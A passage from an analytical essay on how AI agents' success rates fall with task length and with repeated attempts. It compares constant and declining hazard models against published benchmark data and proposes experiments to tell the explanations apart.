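In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) followed models through a task. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn.

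If the error rate had stayed that low, a model that was right on 99% of steps would have had a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that was right on 99.5% would have had the same chance of completing 138. But the error rate rose as the task went on, so even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its trials.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record was part of the cause. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct record, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Errors probably have this effect because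 models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so mistakes in the record make further mistakes more likely.

The two effects change the success curve in different ways. If a single mistake fails the task, only the hazard of that first mistake matters. A longer record can raise that hazard, but earlier mistakes can't, because none have happened yet. Earlier mistakes raise the failure intensity after the first one. This matters in tasks where the agent can still recover, because it is more likely to make another mistake when it needs to correct the first.

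Some models did not have this weakness even in 2025. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training taught them to produce the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or because their input did not include their earlier reasoning. In other models, removing the earlier turns from the record also reduced the problem. Sinha and colleagues based these results on adding numbers, which is far simpler than real work, but they found the same effect in three more realistic tests of agents.

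These results make it unlikely that the older models' hazard declined because the models steadily improved during a task. For newer reasoning models, the results suggest a roughly stable error rate. Combined with a mix of easy and hard tasks, that would be enough to produce the observed curve.

### Newer models

Horizons have since grown quickly. Using a new and harder set of tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of a public model was 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, November 2026).

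A 50% horizon gives only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to determine κ. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be almost nine hours under a constant failure rate and about four hours with a κ of 0.6. The 99% horizons would be 23 minutes and less than a minute and a half, respectively.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizons for that model, released in late 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, compared with 0.32 for a constant failure rate and 0.15 for a shape parameter κ of 0.6. This suggests a κ of about 0.5, but Hamilton's direct fit gave a value similar to those of other models, which puzzled Ord. The data for a single model are noisy, so the discrepancy may mean little.

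OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks in two length ranges. If tasks in the second range are typically twice as long as those in the first, each hazard model predicts the success rate in the second range from the rate in the first.

| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 hours | Predicted for 4–8 hours, constant rate | Predicted for 4–8 hours, κ = 0.6 | Actual success, 4–8 hours |
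|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 31% | 35% |

In both months, success fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would produce, and the implied κ was between 0.4 and 0.5. The declining hazard therefore seems to have lasted into late 2026. The cause may again be a mixture of easier and harder tasks, since the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

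The shape of the failure curve is hard to measure for the longest tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its then-current task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a horizon range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

If κ stays the same while models improve, the gains come from changes in λ, which lower the hazard at every task length. Halving the hazard doubles every horizon only if the hazard is constant, although Forethought's version of Ord's essay says it does so whatever the shape of the curve. With a κ of 0.6, halving the hazard multiplies every horizon by about 3.2, and a 34% reduction is enough to double them, so anyone who takes a doubled horizon to mean half as many failures would overestimate the improvement.

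### Repeated attempts at the same task

Mixtures have a similar effect when a model attempts each task many times and needs to succeed only once. If its chance of success on each attempt is *s*, and it starts afresh each time, the chance that the task is still unsolved after *k* attempts is (1 − *s*)^*k*, which falls exponentially with *k*. At a 50% success rate, one such task in 512 would remain unsolved after nine attempts.

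The average failure rate across many tasks falls much more slowly with repeated attempts than the failure rate on a single task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from small language models that had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. The failure rate on every problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by the same factor.

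The explanation is that *s* differs between problems. Suppose it follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the family used earlier for failure probabilities. The average unsolved share is

∫ (1 − *s*)^*k* · *s*^(*a*−1)(1 − *s*)^(*b*−1) / *B*(*a*, *b*) d*s* = *B*(*a*, *b* + *k*) / *B*(*a*, *b*)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and *B*(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *k* failures simply add *k* to the second parameter. Writing *B*(*a*, *b*) as Γ(*a*)Γ(*b*)/Γ(*a* + *b*) gives, for large *k*,

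unsolved share ≈ [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] · *k*^(−*a*)

which is a power law with exponent *a*. If all values of *s* are equally common, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). It is 50% after one attempt, as it would be if every task had a 50% chance, but 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. With *a* = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only by a factor of about 3.2.

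As in any mixture, the easy tasks tend to drop out first, so an observer who watched only the unsolved tasks might think that they were getting harder. After *k* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*), which has the same form as the expected failure rate of an undiscovered defect in Littlewood's growth model. If all values of *s* are equally common, the chance of success drops from 50% on the first attempt to 1% after 98 failures.

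Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the result does not depend on the beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *a* if, and only if, the number of tasks with success probability near *s* is proportional to *s*^(*a*−1) as *s* approaches zero. The long-run curve therefore depends entirely on the nearly impossible tasks, about which the data provide the least information. With 100 attempts per task, a success probability of one in 1,000 usually looks the same as zero. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, the curve will level off at 5% however many attempts the model makes. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to all the success rates, including the number of tasks never solved, and extrapolating from it. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the averages, but it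 can't distinguish tasks that are very rarely solved from impossible ones either.

### Data that would separate the explanations

For repeated attempts, the mixture explanation is secure because researchers could plot each problem separately. They can't do the same for task length when each task has only one length. Testers could instead build families of similar tasks in several sizes, such as adding one, two, four or eight comparable features to the same program. If success falls exponentially within each family but more slowly in the average across families, the mixture explanation holds for task length too. If κ is still well below 1 within families, something other than the mixture of tasks also contributes to the slower decline.

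Measuring recovery requires a record of what happened during each run. Testers could log every error and whether the agent later corrected it, or plant the same error at the same point in short and long tasks. Recovery can help explain the decline in the failure rate if agents repair, for example, 40% of planted errors in one-hour tasks and 70% in eight-hour tasks, but not if they repair 40% in both.

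METR could test the effect of timing errors by having more people attempt each task and recording their failures as well as their successes. If κ moves towards 1 as the timings become more precise, the original errors caused part of the decline. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can check without more data about who attempted what.

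A constant failure rate and a κ of 0.6 are easy to tell apart on tasks much longer than the agent's horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete about 3 out of 50 four-hour tasks under a constant rate and about 10 with a κ of 0.6. A test of 50 tasks would detect that difference about nine times in ten. The tasks have to be different, since repeated runs of the same few would add little information.
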